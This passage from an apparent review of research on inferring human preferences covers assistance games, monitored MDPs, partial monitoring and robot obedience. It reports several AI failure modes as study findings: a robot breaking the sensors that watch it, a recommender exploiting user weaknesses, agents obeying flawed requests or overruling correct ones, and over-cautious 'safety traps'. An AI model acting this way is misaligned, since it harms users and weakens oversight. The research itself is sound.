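| Asks for each option as often as she believes it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gives uncertain options the benefit of the doubt, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right model, the robot helped every learner who had much room for improvement. Its small loss with the nearly optimal learner reflects imperfect training, since it could have avoided the loss by copying her choices. The robot that ignored learning made things worse in four out of five cases. The first learner would have earned almost four more rewards in fifty without a robot.

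A robot that recognizes that a person is learning can still harm her if it is wrong about how she learns. The robot trained for Thompson sampling left the first learner 2.18 worse off, and the one trained for the nearly optimal learner harmed four of the five. But the robot trained for the first learner also helped the next three in the table, by between 0.33 and 1.76, so some wrong models are safer than others. Nobody knows which wrong model would be safest with real people, because the simulated learners all followed fixed rules and their options never changed.

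The same error made the robot's beliefs worse. In a separate test, the researchers calculated what an observer should believe about the four success rates after seeing five choices. They scored these beliefs by the log-density of the true rates, which is higher when the observer considers the truth more likely. An observer who has seen no choices and considers all success rates equally likely scores 0. For the first learner in the table, the right model scored 0.49, while the model that assumed she already knew what was best scored −0.23. That model also scored below 0 for two other learners, so in all three cases the observer would have had more accurate beliefs without watching the person. A robot cannot discover this overconfidence for itself, because it never sees a reward that might contradict its beliefs.

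In another version of the game, the robot decides each round whether to act or to let the person choose, and it sees her choice only when it lets her choose. The trained network first tried options on her behalf, then let her choose and observed which option she preferred, and finally used that option itself. When the researchers trained it to assume that she already knew what was best, it skipped the stage of trying options for her.

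Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's choices can reveal more about what they want than a rational person's. In their example, an observer tries to infer a driver's preferred speed. A far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes to go fast, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals her preference. In their simulations, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, provided that the observer had the right model. If the observer instead treated the person as rational apart from random slips, its conclusions could again be worse than its starting beliefs. An observer that knew the kind of irrationality but not its exact strength still did better than one that made this assumption.

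### What choices reveal once a person has settled

Even with the right model, an observer can usually learn the order of someone's preferences more easily than how much they prefer one option to another. If a woman has used A 900 times, B 80 times and C 20 times, the order is fairly clear. In *inverse bandit* research, the observer also tries to recover how good each option is. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) shows that this is much harder than finding the order, but possible when observing some kinds of learner. Good learners soon stop using poor options, so neither they nor the observer finds out precisely how poor those options are.

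Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to recover what the learner believes instead of what is true. They consider learners who choose at random but are more likely to pick options they believe are better. Suppose the woman is equally uncertain about arrangements A and B, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each, and asks for A 84% of the time. Under one of their models, she believes A is better by 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2, because 84% and 16% correspond to one standard deviation above and below the middle of a bell curve. If she asked for A 99.9% of the time, the believed difference would be 0.62, and at 99.99% it would be 0.74. An observer who sees 1,000 choices will probably see her ask for B at most once in either case, and so cannot tell the two apart.

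The robot therefore gets less and less information as she makes up her mind. While she is exploring, the method also needs a good estimate of how often she would choose each option at a given moment. In one set of experiments, Petriconi and colleagues obtained this from blocks of 500 to 2,000 choices during which the learner did not update its beliefs. Software can do this, but few people could choose a desk arrangement 500 times without learning from it. Even a perfect reading of her beliefs would not help the woman who gave up on the new arrangement after one bad day, because she sincerely believes that it is bad.

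### The same choices can fit opposite preferences

All these methods assume something about how the person chooses, because without such an assumption her choices do not show what she wants. If the suggestions in the table of desk arrangements (A, A, C, C, B) came from the reverse strategy, staying after a bad day and shifting after a good one, the robot would have to conclude that A and C were both bad and that B was good on one of its two days. The robot could not learn which strategy she was using from more suggestions, because for every set of rewards that fits one strategy, the opposite rewards fit the other.

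Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which states what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, take the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

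The woman who stays in her job may like it and choose well. She may want to leave but be too cautious, as Levitt suspects of many people. She may even want to be miserable and be bad at achieving it. All three explanations predict that she stays. More observation would not help, because the result already assumes that the observer can predict what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an assistant then does, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

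An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that absurd explanations do very well by this standard:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces π.
- She wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and always succeeds.
- She wants never to do what π prescribes, and always fails.

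Once a program can produce her behaviour, each of these explanations takes only a few more lines of code. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are, which seems to require much more information. Reversing any explanation also takes little extra code. If R and p fit her behaviour, then so does the opposite of R paired with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever it is given.

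Their argument that the sensible explanation is more complicated is less secure than the rest, and they state it as a conjecture. If her behaviour really does come from wants and biases, a sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to produce that behaviour. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the sensible one. One could similarly argue that simplicity cannot identify the laws of physics, since "everything happens as it does" also fits all the evidence, but few physicists would be troubled by that.

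But this defence does not make simplicity a safe guide to what she wants. Suppose the reversed explanation is only two bits longer, and the observer halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. It would then favour the sensible explanation by only four to one. An assistant that assigns a 20% chance to her wanting the opposite of everything she seems to want cannot be of much use to her.

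### Adding what the choices leave out

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions can't be learned from behaviour alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives an example: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and this is not a good thing. Programmers may rely on such assumptions without noticing, for instance when they correct an "obvious" error in the data. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of the assumptions would be far too complicated to write by hand.

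A few broad assumptions may help considerably, however. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated agents with various biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, moving around small grids in which some squares gave rewards. A neural network had to learn both the agents' biases and their rewards. The researchers assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids, and also assumed either that the agent is close to rational or that the observer already knows its rewards on some of the grids. They scored each method by how much of the available reward one could collect by acting on its conclusions.

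| What the method assumed | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The agent is rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Biases are learnable, and the agent is close to rational | 86.4% |
| Biases are learnable, and some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Biases are learnable, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

The method in the last row was also better at predicting what the agents would do on new grids. For a perfectly rational agent, for example, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the method that assumed near-rationality. An assistant can therefore predict someone's choices well while learning almost nothing about what that person wants. The learning methods were also limited by a neural network that planned imperfectly. For a rational agent, a method with an exact planner collected 98.1% of the reward, while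 the two successful learning methods collected about 87%.

Good predictions can also serve the wrong purpose. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Whether the user finishes depends partly on how well the video matches their preferences and partly on tricks such as cliffhangers. A system that knew everything about its users got them to finish 77% of its videos, but left them worse off on average than if they had done something else (−2.4 on the model's scale of value). One that chose the video each user would like best got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off (+3). The sizes of these effects follow from the formulas Gorman and Armstrong chose, but the example shows how an assistant that knows its users' weaknesses can exploit them to improve its measured results at the users' expense.

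A more practical reply is that people can say what they want. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), it is much easier to tell a robot to make coffee every morning at 8 than to show it by making coffee at 8 for several days. This is surely right for coffee, but a robot still needs assumptions about how people's words relate to their wants, and someone unsure whether to leave her job cannot state a preference she does not yet have.

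When people do know what they want, they can choose actions that make it clear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much a robot can lose by overlooking this. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The low shape needs the next block at the side. The person wants the low shape and puts a block at the side.

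A robot that thinks she is building as if she were alone reasons that someone who wanted the low shape would certainly put the block at the side, while someone who wanted the tall one would do so half the time. If its initial belief in the low shape was b, its new belief is 2b/(1 + b). A belief of 20% rises only to 33%, so the robot puts the next block on top and completes the tall shape. It would also have completed the tall shape if she had put her block on top, so no move gets her what she wants. If the robot instead expects her to signal her goal, it reasons that she would have built upwards to show that she wanted the tall shape. It therefore takes the block at the side as decisive evidence that she wants the low one.

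If the robot expects a person's choices to be signals, but the person is just building, it may read too much into an arbitrary choice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this concern, but argue that such a robot is still easier for people to steer. Their argument is plausible for a robot that would otherwise be impossible to correct, as in their example, but less reassuring when a person's first choice is only an experiment.

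### Larger games, and games in which the assistant sees the reward

For years researchers could solve assistance games only if the games had about ten possible goals or fewer. The Minecraft game described earlier has vastly more. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard training method, which adjusts the assistant according to the rewards that follow its actions. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, probably because most of the blocks it placed early on were wrong. In their own method, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan of the house and the person's next move, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions. With a simulated builder, this assistant completed about 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the builder had to place or remove from 200 to 158.

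Simulating the builder required a model of the person. Models that pursued the goal efficiently built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of real people predicted well but built too slowly. Combining the two approaches produced the best assistants. When real people worked with the final assistant, they needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

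These results do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researchers had information that behaviour alone does not provide. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and showed them which house to build, so they could see how people act on a known goal. Shah and colleagues similarly assumed that some rewards are known. Researchers cannot assign someone a preference about her own job the way they can assign her a house to build.

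The newest theoretical results avoid the problem in another way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance game in which the person's preference may change every round. It gives the first efficient learning methods for both players that provably approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

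Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that standard grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person communicate a new strategy to the assistant through their actions, the total shortfall grows roughly in proportion to √T, and halving the average takes only about four times as many rounds.

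In this game, unlike in Chan and colleagues' bandit, the assistant sees the reward after every round. It keeps a separate record for each action the person might take, and uses the reward to judge whether its response to that action was good. A chatbot that had advised the woman to leave her job would have no reward to record until somebody told it how she was getting on.

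## An agent that must act to make its reward visible

A chatbot that never hears how the woman's year went could ask her. She might find the question intrusive, and answering it would do nothing for her career. But if enough people answered, the chatbot's developers could learn which advice tends to work, and later users would get better help. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents like this, which can influence whether they see their reward but may incur a penalty for doing so.

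The paper's example is a household robot that cleans dishes and sometimes spills water. If it spills water while the owner is out, and the floor dries before the owner returns, nobody complains. The spill was still bad, because the owner would have objected to it. A robot that treated silence as approval might learn to be careless in an empty house, or to break the sensors that monitor it.

The model therefore separates what an action is worth from whether the robot finds out:

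1. The robot observes the state of the *environment*, such as where the dishes are, and of the *monitor*, such as whether the owner is home.
2. It chooses an action in the environment, such as carrying a glass, and an action that affects the monitor, such as asking the owner to watch.
3. The environment produces a reward *e* for what the robot did. The monitor produces a reward *m* of its own, often a cost, such as the owner's lost time.
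4. The robot sees *m*. In place of *e* it sees whatever the monitor shows, which may be a blank.
5. Both states change, and the next step begins.

The robot's score is the discounted sum of *e* + *m* over all steps, including those on which it saw a blank. It needs to see some of the rewards but, unlike the assistant in an assistance game, doesn't have to infer them from anyone's choices.

When an agent can't see its reward, counting it as zero and ignoring the step both fail. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) simulated a robot that received a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and could ask for monitoring at a penalty of 0.2 per step. A version that counted unseen rewards as zero never stopped asking, presumably because watering seemed worthless without monitoring. Another version ignored steps with unseen rewards,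 so it learned about watering only when monitored and asked for monitoring whenever it watered. A third version used the rewards it had seen to estimate the unseen ones. It soon stopped asking, and its score came close to the best possible.

### Two coins and a button

Estimating rewards in this way works only if the agent sees enough of them, and an agent may never take the actions that reveal them. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts one step from the small coin. It receives the value of any coin it collects, but sees that value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best plan is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but an agent that doesn't know which coin is larger has to push it to find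 out.

Suppose the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, pressing the button subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward, and the agent collects one coin per attempt. A common way to make agents explore is *optimism*, which means assuming that anything untried is excellent until experience shows otherwise. An optimistic agent might start by valuing both coins at 2. This would work well if the agent could always see what it earned. It would take the nearer coin, see 0.1, lower its estimate, try the other coin, see 1 and stay with that one.

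With the button, the agent takes the small coin, which is nearer, and sees a blank, so its estimate stays at 2. The other coin also seems to be worth 2 but is further away. The agent estimates that pushing the button first would reduce its total to 1.8. It therefore takes the small coin on every attempt and never discovers its mistake.

An agent that pushed the button on its first two attempts, and tried a different coin each time, would earn −0.1 and then 0.8, for a total of 0.7. The optimist would have 0.2 by then. After ten attempts, the agent would have 8.7 and the optimist 1.0.

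Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability it assigns to that option being the best, fails for the same reason. An agent that knew what the coins were worth would never push the button, whatever their values. Thompson sampling takes only actions that might be part of the best plan, so it never pushes the button either. The optimistic agent gets stuck with a coin that it collects every time, unlike the woman who gave up on a new desk arrangement after one bad day, who got stuck because she stopped trying it.

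### Exploring without relying on the reward

The algorithm that Parisi and colleagues propose separates exploring from earning. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each situation, and finds the combination with the lowest count, N. After t steps, the agent goes to try that combination if

log(t) / N > threshold

and otherwise does whatever it currently estimates to be best. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, the agent aims for about 7 tries of everything after 1,000 steps and 14 after a million, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time. To reach rarely tried actions quickly, it also learns how to get from any situation to any other. Blanks do not interfere with this, because the agent can always see where it is.

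The researchers tested the algorithm on small simulated worlds with five kinds of monitor. One hid half of all non-zero rewards at random, and another showed a reward whenever the agent accepted a penalty of 0.2 to see it. The others required the agent to push a button, find the one expert available at the time, or carry out a series of penalised actions in the right order. Each test was run 100 times. Of the six algorithms, only the new one found the best behaviour in the vast majority of runs in every world. Optimism did best when all rewards were visible and actions had predictable effects, but hiding rewards at random was enough to make it settle on poor behaviour.

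The algorithm's guarantee applies only if the agent can get from any situation to any other, as often as it likes, and can see every reward in at least some circumstances. A simulated agent can meet the first condition by walking back down the corridor to try the other coin, but a woman who resigns usually can't return to her old job to compare.

### Rewards that nobody will ever show

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three paths. One leads to a snake and another to gold bars. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. An optimistic agent would keep taking the third path, hoping to learn something. The paper's algorithm eventually assumes the worst about that path and takes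 the gold.

An agent that assumed the worst from the beginning would never look for rewards that it could have seen. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, the agent seeks out actions whose rewards it has not yet seen. It gives up gradually, using an upper estimate of the chance that another try would reveal the reward. After n tries that all produced blanks, this is

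1 − exp(−c / n)

where c sets how persistent the agent is. With c = 3, the estimate is 26% after ten blanks and 3% after a hundred. In "optimize" episodes, the agent acts on what it has learned and treats any reward it has never seen as the lowest possible. In practice, the number of "observe" episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, so they become rare.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove a limit on how many steps the agent will spend doing noticeably worse than the best cautious behaviour. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. They also show that, for a simpler bandit problem, this is essentially the best any algorithm can achieve. If a similar rule applied to chatbots, learning from follow-up questions could take twenty times as long when only one user in twenty answers as when everyone does. Even that estimate assumes that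 the users who answer had typical results.

The new algorithm did better than the 2024 one in 43 of 48 benchmark tests and about equally well in the other five. It also learned to avoid cells with permanently hidden rewards, which the older algorithm kept visiting because nothing corrected its random initial guesses. When the researchers told the agent in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

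The test of hidden rewards favoured caution, however. The hidden cells carried a penalty of −10, the lowest reward in that world, so assuming the worst happened to be right. If they had contained a high reward, the cautious agent would never have collected it. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the older algorithm can learn to avoid such cells if it starts with pessimistic guesses. And if every reward is hidden, pessimism gives no guidance, because all options look equally bad.

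An agent can sometimes estimate rewards it can't see by assuming that similar things have similar value. In another of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's simulations, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of a room. Its observations couldn't rule out that plants on the right should stay dry, but a neural network trained on the left half predicted rewards on the right almost as well as on the left. The researchers then put cacti in the right half, and watering one lost the robot a point. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants there, even though it could tell the two apart.

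To make the robot more careful with unfamiliar plants, the researchers trained 500 networks from different random starting points. The networks' outputs tend to differ on things absent from their training, so the researchers repeatedly drew ten networks and trained the robot to do well according to either the most pessimistic one or the most pessimistic five. Without this precaution, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about four times per episode, though the number varied widely between runs. The cautious versions watered it about 80% less, and watered ordinary plants somewhat more often than before. Nothing the robot had seen showed whether the unfamiliar plants needed water, so the same caution could have kept it from watering a plant that did.

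### Two tables that describe a learning problem

*Partial monitoring* is an older theory that leaves out states and movement but allows any kind of feedback, not just rewards. Researchers can often use it to tell from a problem's description whether the problem can be learned. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) describes each problem by two tables. For each action in each possible case, the *loss matrix* gives how bad the action is, and the *feedback matrix* gives what the learner sees. The learner knows both tables but sees neither the loss nor which case has come up.

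One of their examples is *apple tasting*. A grower can either sell an apple or taste it. The grower loses 1 by selling a rotten apple, and also loses 1 by tasting a healthy one, because a tasted apple can't be sold. The grower finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it.

| Action | If the apple is rotten | If the apple is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | Loss 1, feedback "sold" | Loss 0, feedback "sold" |
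| Taste | Loss 0, feedback "bitter" | Loss 1, feedback "sweet" |

Suppose first that the taster has a cold that makes every apple taste bitter. Both entries in the second row of the feedback matrix are then the same, "bitter". The orchard cannot distinguish a harvest that is 75% rotten from one that is 25% rotten:

1. If 75% are rotten, selling loses 0.75 per apple on average and tasting loses 0.25, so each sale adds 0.5 to the regret.
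2. If 25% are rotten, the losses are reversed, and each tasting adds 0.5.
3. The feedback is the same in both harvests, so the orchard will sell the same share of apples, s, in both. Its regret per apple is 0.5s in the first harvest and 0.5(1 − s) in the second.
4. These add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more.

The orchard must therefore risk a regret of at least 250 over 1,000 apples and at least 250,000 over a million, so experience does not lower the minimum per apple. The choice of policy still matters, because tossing a coin for each apple guarantees a regret of 250 per 1,000 in either harvest, while always selling risks 500. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) lists a finer comparison of methods for such problems as an open question.

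When the cold clears, healthy apples taste sweet again. This changes only one entry in the feedback matrix, from "bitter" to "sweet", but the orchard can now learn how many apples are rotten by tasting some at random. It can taste less often once selling is clearly better, so its average regret per apple falls towards zero.

Deciding whether to hire a candidate or X-ray a patient has the same structure as deciding whether to taste. The doctor who X-rayed only feverish patients could also have X-rayed 100 of the other 900, chosen at random. That would have given the doctor about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 25 missed cases and learning that pneumonia does not always cause a fever. Most of those 100 patients would not have needed the X-ray.

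### When the feedback is good enough

To choose well, a learner needs to know how the losses of two actions compare, not what each of them is. A problem is *globally observable* if the learner can estimate the difference between any two actions by combining feedback from all the actions available. Formally, the learner must be able to assign a number w to each piece of feedback so that, in every case x,

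loss(a, x) − loss(b, x) = Σ w(c, feedback from c in x)

where the sum runs over all actions c. In apple tasting, "bitter" gets +1, "sweet" gets −1 and "sold" gets 0, because selling costs one more than tasting if the apple is rotten and one less if it is healthy. When the taster has a cold, "bitter" would have to be both +1 and −1.

Two actions are close competitors, roughly, if they can tie for best. A problem is *locally observable* if the feedback from any two close competitors is enough to compare them, so the learner never has to take a third, inferior action just to gather information.

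A spam filter shows the difference. It can label an email as spam, label it as legitimate, or ask the user. A wrong label incurs a loss of 1, and the filter learns the correct label only by asking. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, point out that this problem is locally observable only if the loss from asking is less than 0.5. If that loss is 0.3, asking is the best choice whenever the chance of spam is between 30% and 70%, because guessing would have a higher expected loss. The filter therefore learns from questions that were worth asking anyway. If the loss from asking is above 0.5, guessing the likelier label always has a lower expected loss for the current email, so asking is useful only for what it teaches the filter about later emails.

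The filter can still learn, but more slowly. Asking about m emails reduces its reward by about m and leaves its estimate of how common spam is off by roughly 1/√m. Acting on that estimate for T emails can reduce its reward by about another T/√m, for a total loss of m + T/√m. This total is smallest when m is roughly T^(2/3). For a million emails, that means about 10,000 questions and a total loss in the tens of thousands.

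Every finite problem belongs to one of four classes. The table gives the lowest regret a learner can guarantee in each class over T rounds, omitting constants and, in some cases, logarithmic factors.

| Class | Condition | Regret | Average per round when T grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best in every case | 0 | Stays at zero |
| Easy | Locally observable | √T | Falls to about 1/32 |
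| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | Falls to 1/10 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | Does not fall |

Antos and colleagues proved this for nearly all problems with two possible cases, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* completed the classification. The classes describe only how regret grows. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) points out that the existing guarantees for easy problems include a constant that can be arbitrarily large, so a problem classed as easy could still take impractically long to learn.

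### Apple tasting with two language models

The original theory treats every apple alike, but a learner usually knows something about each case. Balagopalan and colleagues consider a service that answers questions with either a cheap, weak language model or an expensive, strong one. The service can learn whether the weak model's answer was right only if it pays for the strong model and compares the two answers. This is apple tasting with a different penalty for each mistake. If a wrong answer is twice as bad as paying for the strong model, the service should pay whenever the weak model's chance of being wrong exceeds 50%.

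That chance differs from question to question, so the service needs a model to predict it. Earlier methods with the best possible growth in regret either relied on a calculation that nobody knew how to do efficiently or worked only with restricted kinds of prediction model. The new method works efficiently with a much wider range of models. For easy problems, it chooses each action that looks worse than the best with probability

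1 / (k + κ × gap)

where k is the number of competing actions, gap is the estimated extra loss, and κ sets how strongly the method favours the better-looking action. With two actions and κ = 100, an action that looks 0.1 worse gets a probability of about 8%, and one that looks 0.5 worse about 2%. The probability never reaches zero, so the service never stops checking entirely. For hard problems, the method usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally picks one at random.

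Balagopalan and colleagues tested this on 12,648 questions with two small, older models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-2-13B. Across the penalties they tried for a wrong answer, their method had a lower total loss than CBPSide, an established alternative. A simple method that explores first and then commits, which should do worse in the long run, was competitive because there were few questions relative to the 138 features describing each one.

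The researchers tuned every method using the losses, which a real service in this position would not see. They also counted the strong model as correct by definition. The service therefore learns to predict when the weak model will disagree with the strong one, and it records a success when both give the same bad advice.

### What an assistant would need to ask

A chatbot that advises people about their jobs may be in the position of the taster with a cold. If people are equally likely to press thumbs-up whether the advice will turn out well or badly, a million more ratings will not show which advice is better. A follow-up question a year later could make the problem learnable, provided that the answers depend on how things went. But the question might annoy the person who answers it more than it could ever benefit them, which could make the problem hard instead of easy, though not hopeless.

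A learner can use feedback that doesn't report the outcome if it knows how to interpret that feedback. The robot that rearranged the desk could learn from the woman's suggestions because it knew her strategy. In partial monitoring, the learner knows what each signal could mean because it knows the feedback matrix. An assistant that has to guess what people mean by "it went fine" lacks that knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations of behaviour amount to swapping the labels "bitter" and "sweet", and a learner with those labels swapped would grow more confident in the wrong policy with each apple it tasted.

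Follow-up questions may also fail to separate good advice from bad. If people report much the same benefit from any suggestion they follow, as they did in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, asking them a year later takes extra effort and the problem remains hopeless. The developers would need a question whose answers differ between good and bad advice, such as whether the woman is still in the new job and whether she is looking for another.

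## A robot that takes orders and what obedience costs

People who know what they want still sometimes give an assistant the wrong orders. Someone might tell a chatbot to save a report under a certain name, forgetting that another file already has it, and lose the older file. An obedient assistant carries out such mistakes. An assistant that acts on its own estimate of what the person wants can avoid some of them, but it may also overrule orders that were right. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out when each kind of assistant serves people better. One of its examples is a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

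### Orders as evidence

Suppose a robot books train tickets for a woman who travels often. Each trip is one round of an assistance game:

1. Both see the available trains and their features, such as price and journey time.
2. The woman orders one of the trains.
3. The robot books that train or a different one.
4. She receives a reward, which the robot does not see.

The reward is a weighted sum of the train's features. She knows the weights, which never change, and the robot has to estimate them from her orders. Because she already knows what she wants, the robot can't lock her into a poor choice by copying her, as the desk robot could. But she makes mistakes. She orders a particular train with probability proportional to exp(reward / noise), so more noise means more mistakes. This is the same rule as before, with 1/noise in place of β.

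Milli and colleagues compare robots by two measures:

obedience = P(the robot takes the ordered action)

autonomy advantage = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

P stands for probability and E for expected value. A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0, so a robot can only have a positive advantage if it sometimes disobeys.

In a simple example, every trip is a choice between a fast train and a cheap one, and the one she prefers is always better by one unit of reward. The robot starts with even odds on which she prefers, and it knows she orders the right one 80% of the time. Each order for the fast train multiplies the odds that she prefers it by four, and each order for the cheap train divides them by four. If she orders the fast train on eight of her first ten trips, the odds reach 4,096 to 1. When she orders the cheap train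 on the eleventh, they fall to 1,024 to 1, and the robot still books the fast train.

In the long run, this robot obeys about 80% of her orders and almost always books the right train. Its autonomy advantage approaches 0.2 per trip, which is what an obedient robot would lose by carrying out her mistaken orders.

### Why a correct model does no worse on average

The main theorem is that a robot with a correct model never has a negative autonomy advantage if it always picks the option with the highest expected reward. This holds because the robot uses all her orders, including the latest, to calculate the expected reward of every option, and the train she ordered is one of them. It books a different train only if that train has a higher expected reward, and with a correct model those expectations are right on average.

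Blind obedience is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never makes a mistake, the robot can rule out any weights under which one of her orders would not be the best choice. Her latest order is then the best option under all the weights that remain, so the robot has no reason to overrule it. If she makes mistakes, the robot will eventually know her weights well enough to recognize some of those mistakes and do better by correcting them.

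The guarantee is an average over the people the robot might serve, so it doesn't protect each of them. Suppose 90% of travellers prefer cheap trains, the rest prefer fast ones, and everyone orders the train they prefer 80% of the time. Out of every 100 new customers, 26 will order the fast train on their first trip, 18 of them by mistake. The robot does best by overruling all 26, but the eight who wanted the fast train would have been better off with an obedient robot.

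### A careless person has more to gain, but later

The more mistakes people make, the more a robot can eventually gain by correcting them. But each order is then weaker evidence of what they want, so the robot learns more slowly. The table shows the autonomy advantage for the woman choosing between two trains if she orders the right one 80% or 60% of the time.

| Trip | Right 80% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
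|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 11th | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 21st | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| In the long run | 0.20 | 0.40 |

On the third trip, the robot can overrule an order that conflicts with the first two. This helps the careful woman more, because her first two orders are more likely to be right. From the seventeenth trip on, the careless woman gains more. Someone who ordered at random would benefit most from a robot that knew what she wanted, but no robot could learn that from her orders.

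Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. In each round, a simulated person chose among ten options with ten features each. The researchers drew the person's weights and the options' features from bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They set the noise level at 2, except when studying its effect. At that level, the simulated person was about 2.7 times as likely to order an option as one worth two units less. Milli and colleagues' published code reproduces all the experiments.

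All the people in the experiments were simulated, and they made exactly the kind of random mistakes built into the robot's model. The simulations therefore can't show how well such a robot would infer what a real person wants.

### When assistants carry out mistakes

Real orders are often incomplete as well as mistaken. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from the current account, which leads to overdraft fees.

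To test whether language models could work out such unstated goals, researchers gave several models planning problems that included only some of a simulated person's goals. The models also saw the plan the person expected, which contained clues to the rest. None of the models asked a question unless told to. The most successful, Qwen3.5-27B, identified 44% to 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. It found all of them, without adding false ones, in only 15% to 56% of cases.

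Models that operate computers can also be too obedient. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine of them, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, on 90 tasks that called for more than carrying out the request, for instance because it was ambiguous, contradictory or impossible. On average, the models went ahead anyway in 80.8% of cases, and they sometimes justified an action by saying the user had requested it. The tasks were designed to expose this behaviour, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably much lower, and newer models may do better.

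Disobedience has its own risks. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that always does what it is asked is not useful and may be unsafe, but that machines can also be wrong to refuse, and people should then be able to reject the refusal. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models an assistant that overrides instructions to prevent harm. The assistant can end up in a "safety trap", where it avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves what the person wanted.

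### When the model leaves something out

The booking robot may overrule good orders because it doesn't know about something the woman cares about. Suppose she can choose between three trains:

| Journey time | Price | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | £40 | 1 |
| 3 hours | £35 | 0 |
| 4 hours | £20 | 1 |

She has a heavy suitcase and tells the robot to book the three-hour train because it is direct. The robot's model includes only price and journey time. If an hour is worth more than £5 to her, the two-hour train looks better than the one she ordered. If an hour is worth less than £15, the four-hour train looks better. At least one of these must be true, so the robot can't explain her order by any value of her time. It treats the order as a mistake and books a train with a change, and it will do the same whenever she faces this choice.

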